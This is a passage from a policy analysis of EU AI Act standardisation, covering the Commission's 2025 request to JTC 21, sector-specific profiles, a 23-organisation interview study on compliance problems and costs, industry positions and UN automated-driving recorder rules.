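The 2025 request allows standards to include specifications for particular sectors, which it calls "vertical specifications". It also requires all the standards to use common terminology and to be consistent with existing and future sector standards. JTC 21 could therefore write a common core of controls and add sector profiles without going beyond the request, but the request expires in February 2027.

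The request is less clear about human oversight. Its general part mentions specific requirements for vertical specifications on human oversight, but the section on that topic contains only the general instruction to cover Article 14. By contrast, the section on accuracy requires metrics suited to certain kinds of system, where justified. The committee may write sector rules on stopping a system, but the request doesn't specify what those rules should contain.

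The joint standards that the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request could also serve as profiles. But they would cover only products in Annex I, so recruitment and credit scoring would still need another solution.

### What companies said in 2025

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations, with between 5 and about 4,000 staff, in sectors that included healthcare, finance, manufacturing, transport and law. The companies' problems depended heavily on what they were already used to:

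| Sector | What the interviews found |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | Larger organisations could reuse their experience with medical device law, but combining image analysis with language processing created new uncertainty |
| Manufacturing | Firms expected the standards to fit existing quality management, but found it hard to document AI decisions on fast production lines |
| Finance | Start-ups feared that overly prescriptive rules would favour established institutions |
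| Legal technology | Duties to keep logs conflicted with professional secrecy, which varies between countries |
| Transport | Companies found that nearly all their dynamic systems, even route planning, might count as high-risk |
| Education | Companies without earlier experience of regulation struggled to interpret the standards |

The transport companies' concern is probably smaller now, because software that is used only to improve efficiency no longer counts as a safety component. The conflict in legal technology is harder to solve with sector profiles. If French and German secrecy rules differ, a single European profile for legal software could not specify what every provider may log.

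Cost is a reason to limit the number of profiles. Providers interviewed for one study expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, and one medical technology company estimated that certification would cost more than €200,000. Most interviewees thought a single standard typically takes 12 months to implement. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, which summarises the study, gives a range of 6 to 12 months.

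Kilian and colleagues recommend far fewer standards than the roughly 35 JTC 21 was planning, but they also want clear thresholds and detailed guidance for each sector. These aims are difficult to combine because fewer standards leave less room for each sector's thresholds. One solution would be to put the few thresholds that affect safety into standards and publish worked examples as free guidance.

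The study is useful evidence of what companies found difficult, but 23 interviews cannot show how common each problem is. It also predates the public drafts, so the interviewees were reacting to what they expected the standards to say. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, and so has a professional interest in how these standards turn out.

### What industry and sector committees want

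Bitkom, a German digital industry association, wants standards to draw on existing industry practice wherever possible to avoid inconsistencies. In *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, it also asked for 24 more months before the high-risk requirements apply, but the legislators granted less.

Reusing existing practice would work well for a robot manufacturer, which could keep its emergency stop and add AI-specific tests. It would not be enough where the older standard has a different purpose. For example, an emergency-stop standard protects people from physical injury, and a company could comply with it fully while its AI system discriminated against them. The Commission's request allows for such cases by requiring a harmonised standard to identify where another standard it relies on has different objectives.

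Vehicle regulators have been developing their own common core. In 2026 a UN working group was preparing recorder provisions for a wider regulation on automated driving systems, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The group had moved its guidance into annexes of the draft and expected to resolve the last two issues before meetings in June. Sweden's representative asked whether it also planned to align the recorder rules in Regulation 157, which shows that even one sector can end up with two versions of the same log.
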